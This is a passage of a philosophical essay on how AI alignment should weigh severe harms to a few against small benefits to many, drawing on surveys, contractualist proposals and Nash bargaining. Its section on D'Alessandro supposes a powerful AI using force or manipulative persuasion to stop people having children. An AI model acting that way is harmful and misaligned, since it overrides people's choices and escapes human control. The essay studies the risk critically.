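In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) put choices of this kind to a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers were surprised that 44% did not always give priority to the group facing the greater harm, even when the groups were the same size. Of the other 56%, only a fifth gave answers that fit unlimited aggregation, a category that includes prioritarianism as well as summing. More than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation.

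That is about 11% of the whole sample for unlimited aggregation and somewhat over 28% for limited aggregation. The survey therefore shows that summing is unpopular, but not that most people support limited aggregation. The 44% are hard to interpret. In earlier surveys, people often said that two equally large groups should have equal priority even when one was much sicker. They may have believed in equal access to treatment, or they may just have been unwilling to choose.

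Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, ran three experiments with 383 people in total. They found widespread support for both judgments behind limited aggregation: we should save a thousand people from paraplegia rather than one from death, but one from death rather than any number from a brief migraine. People were just as firm that, in Kamm's sore throat case, a trivial benefit should not determine whose life we save. This counts against Sequential Claims-Matching, under which the sore throat does determine the choice, and supports Steuwer's veto.

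Kneer and Viehoff's last experiment gives less support to Voorhoeve and Steuwer's test, which treats a smaller claim as relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's larger one. Participants said how far they could permissibly favour themselves and which claims should count in a choice between strangers, and their answers to the two questions were not significantly correlated. The test might still be a good justification for limited aggregation, since people can be inconsistent, but it doesn't seem to explain why they find limited aggregation attractive.

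At least one country, the Netherlands, has put a version of the view into practice. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, its health institute measures how much an illness reduces a year's worth of healthy life. If the reduction is less than a tenth, the patient has no claim on public money that could instead pay for life-saving treatment. This cut-off is fixed, whereas under Aggregate Relevant Claims it depends on who else needs help.

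### What popular support can show

Luptakova and Voorhoeve give two reasons to care about public opinion. First, moral theories usually have to fit our considered judgments about cases, so a theory loses support if it conflicts with judgments most people hold firmly. Second, public institutions act in people's name and may lose legitimacy if they use principles people find unreasonable. The second reason also applies to a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, but less directly, because the company isn't elected.

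But surveys can't settle which rule is right. They usually ask about one pair of options at a time, and judgments that each look sensible can together form a cycle. Few respondents who endorse limited aggregation will have considered what it implies when there is a third option. Voorhoeve also offers one explanation that would discredit the popular view that saving a life comes before any number of minor cures, and another that would vindicate it. He thinks we need both better surveys and moral argument to decide between them.

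Choosing the most popular rule is also a way of aggregating preferences. If 10,000 users voted on whether severe losses should have priority, the 9,993 who stood to gain from the agreeable manner could outvote the other seven. People are less able to favour their own side if they don't know which side they are on. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) found that people who chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position in a group were more likely to favour the worst off than people who knew their position.

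People who don't know what position they will hold choose more impartially, but they can still disagree about the rule. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined such a choice, but Rawls concluded that people would choose maximin and Harsanyi that they would choose the sum.

### Principles instead of totals

Some researchers think developers should stop looking for a better way to combine preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators usually answer a narrow question, such as whether a response follows the instructions. Their answers are evidence about whether the response meets that standard, not about anyone's overall welfare. If most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a system that weights all annotators' answers equally will learn to ignore it too.

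Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training each system to meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the standards could give copyright holders a veto. This approach is contractualist in a broad sense, because it relies on agreement instead of adding up preferences. If the people affected can't negotiate, developers could use the standards those people would agree to.

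Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. A user prone to mania can object to a principle that lets a chatbot endorse dangerous plans. Another user's only objection to a stricter principle is that it makes conversations slightly less pleasant. If we compare these objections one at a time, the first is much stronger, however many other users there are. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention a weaker standard, on which an agreement is fair if everyone gains from a fair starting point. They lean towards a more demanding standard like Scanlon's, on which a principle must be justifiable to each person, but they don't examine the question in full. Their example compares one person's severe illness with another's inconvenience from wearing a mask, so it doesn't show what to do when a million people are inconvenienced.

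*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes a method for choosing actions, meant for machines such as household robots. It constructs an argument for or against an action from each person's point of view. Each argument must appeal to how the action affects that person, in terms that anyone in the same position could use. The framework then compares the arguments by strength, regardless of how many are on each side. A severe harm to one person therefore outweighs any number of inconveniences. For the same reason, one death would outweigh a million cases of paralysis, which is why many critics of summing prefer limited aggregation.

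Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process. In their view, telling a system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance when several parties have a stake, and doesn't justify its behaviour to the people affected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly calls for principles that define the scope of each party's claims, and suggests that these should result from fair deliberation and have people's active support.

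On this view, the principles people arrive at determine what happens to someone facing a severe harm. The seven can lose if deliberation ends in a majority vote. Requiring unanimity would give them a veto, but it would also give one to anyone who pretends to be at risk. Gabriel argues elsewhere that AI systems to which norms of justice apply must support citizens' rights and give particular attention to the worst off. That requirement would rule out some results of a vote, but it doesn't specify how much the worst off may lose.

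*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on Gabriel's approach, proposes respecting claims in proportion to their strength and recommends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. A weighted lottery would combine the two ideas, but even a fair procedure like this has to specify whether small claims add up. In the chatbot example, each of the seven has a claim of 1,000 against the agreeable manner, and each of the others has a claim of one in its favour. The agreeable manner wins 59% of the time if the lottery adds up the claims on each side, but about 0.1% of the time if it uses only the strongest claim on each side.

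### Bargaining and the return of the trade

Negotiating with everyone a system affects would take a lot of time and resources. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that systems approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on this when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. A system might apply a stored rule to a familiar case, but simulate a negotiation between the people involved when the case is harder.

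They suggest defining the ideal agreement as the one that maximises the product of people's gains over what they would have without cooperating. An agreement must leave each person better off than this baseline. A developer must impose that condition separately, because two people's losses would multiply to a positive number. If the baseline is the blunt chatbot, the seven can refuse the agreeable manner.

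But the protection depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is no chatbot at all, and the blunt manner is worth 1,100 units to every user. The agreeable manner is then worth 1,101 units to most users and 100 to the seven, so everyone is still better off than with no chatbot. With 9,993 other users, the product is larger for the blunt manner, but with about 18,500 it is larger for the agreeable one. Enough small gains can therefore still outweigh the severe losses, as is generally true under Nash welfare, though it takes more of them than under a sum.

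Whether people accept a rule also depends on when they are asked. Levine and colleagues require only that each person be better off "in expectation", so everyone would accept the agreeable manner if all users were equally at risk, but the 70 users prone to mania would refuse it if they knew they were prone to it.

One of the shortcuts reintroduces summing. When negotiation would take too many resources, the system may maximise expected welfare using weights that people have agreed on in advance. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default, which makes the shortcut equivalent to sum-ranking. A system that used the shortcut for routine updates could therefore approve a severe harm that the full negotiation would have rejected, unless the system first recognised that the stakes were high.

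They tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases that AI agents might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, which were easier, only the rule-breaker would benefit. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right by the researchers' own labels, while models that only followed rules did poorly on the harder cases. Letting the model choose its method gave high accuracy with less computation. Neither half included cases where one person's severe loss had to be weighed against small gains to many.

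In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version based on impartial deliberation. This would address a weakness of bargaining, in which people with poor alternatives may have to accept bad terms. Someone who can't afford a doctor may gain from even a careless medical chatbot, but we wouldn't ordinarily think this makes the carelessness fair.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. That is plausible for a norm against severe harm, but people may still disagree about which harms are severe. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to make a system's controversial answers legitimate where people reasonably disagree.

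### Could contractualist rules be dangerous?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a powerful AI system might endanger humanity by following moral rules that seem averse to harm. His argument about contractualism runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without their consent.
2. Having a child exposes that child to serious harms, and the child can't consent beforehand.
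3. If the child never exists, nobody has been wronged.
4. So having children is wrong.
5. A powerful system that believed this might expect people to use it to bring many more people into existence, and might try to stop them. If it cared only about minimising its own future wrongs, it might resort to force. If it could not use force, it might persuade people to stop having children.

The first premise is stronger than Scanlon's theory requires. Scanlon asks us to compare objections to permitting something with objections to forbidding it, and a ban on having children would greatly burden many people. D'Alessandro recognises that few people would agree to principles that required extinction, but replies that a system certain of its own moral principles might dismiss their objections as irrational. Such certainty would be dangerous with any theory. D'Alessandro himself says that standard consequentialist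 systems would take unsafe actions, such as sacrificing many human test subjects, whenever doing so maximised expected utility. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep systems uncertain and under human control, but not to prefer summing.

The possibility that a system could persuade people to choose extinction is harder to dismiss. D'Alessandro cites Finneron-Burns's conclusion that Scanlon's theory provides no obvious objection to voluntary extinction. Total utilitarians can object that extinction would prevent many good lives, but contractualists can't, because people who never exist have no complaints to consider. A contractualist could still object if the system manipulated people into the choice, although D'Alessandro doubts that we can draw a clear line between manipulation and very skilful persuasion.

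He argues separately against non-aggregative rules, targeting Taurek's view that numbers don't count. If a million deaths are no worse than one, a system has no particular reason to prevent the million deaths rather than the one. If it had to choose between preventing extinction and preventing the loss of half the population, flipping a fair coin would leave a 50% chance of extinction, and even a lottery weighted by the number of people at risk would leave a one-in-three chance.

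This is a strong objection to any rule that ignores numbers when the losses are equal. It applies to the framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, in which a million equally strong arguments count for no more than one. It also applies to maximin if everyone who dies ends up at the same lowest level. But leximin, prioritarianism and limited aggregation all rank one death as better than two, and D'Alessandro accepts that limited aggregation avoids the problem. So a developer can put Jones's suffering ahead of the football audience's enjoyment without treating one death and a million as equally bad.

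A developer could add an absolute ban on catastrophic harm to whatever moral theory the system uses, but D'Alessandro objects that almost every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a strict ban would forbid nearly everything. If we forbid only actions above a certain level of risk, the level is arbitrary. We also need a way to choose when every option is forbidden, for instance between a thousand deaths and extinction. A developer who uses such a ban therefore needs a second rule that ranks violations by severity and number.

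D'Alessandro's arguments mostly concern systems powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. He accepts that moral theories may be useful for more limited systems, including chatbots. A company can use leximin to compare two conversational styles, and keep people in charge of the decision, without giving its chatbot a theory about whether humans should reproduce.

### A different system for each person

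Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between people. In the earlier example, ninety people each gain 0.1 from manner A and ten each lose 1.0, so total utility is 81 if everyone gets A and 82 if everyone gets B. If each person gets the manner that suits them, the total is 91 and nobody loses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement matters less where a system has minimal effects on third parties, because each person can use a system that follows their own goals.

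The developer still has to choose a manner for users she knows little about. Each of the ten loses 1.0 from getting A, and each of the ninety loses 0.1 from getting B. If p is the chance that a new user belongs to the ten, B has the higher expected utility when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. By the same reasoning, an agreeable chatbot has the higher expected utility for a user with unknown risk if seven users in 10,000 would each lose 1,000 units from it and the rest would each gain one. Because a default setting is a shared choice, the usual disagreement about aggregation applies to it.

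Personalisation also doesn't help when people prefer what harms them. A chatbot that adapts to a man in a manic episode may learn to praise his plans more warmly. He might want something different once he recovers, so the developer has to decide which of his preferences to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that we could aggregate a person's preferences over time, but we would then need to decide how much weight to give past, present and future ones.

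Many requests affect other people too. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help persuade her elderly father to sign over his house. Helping her may harm him, and he has no say in how she sets up the assistant. Levine and colleagues would limit personalisation so that an agent can't severely or permanently harm others. That limit has to apply to every user's assistant, so people who would benefit from a loose limit still have to share one with people who need a strict one.
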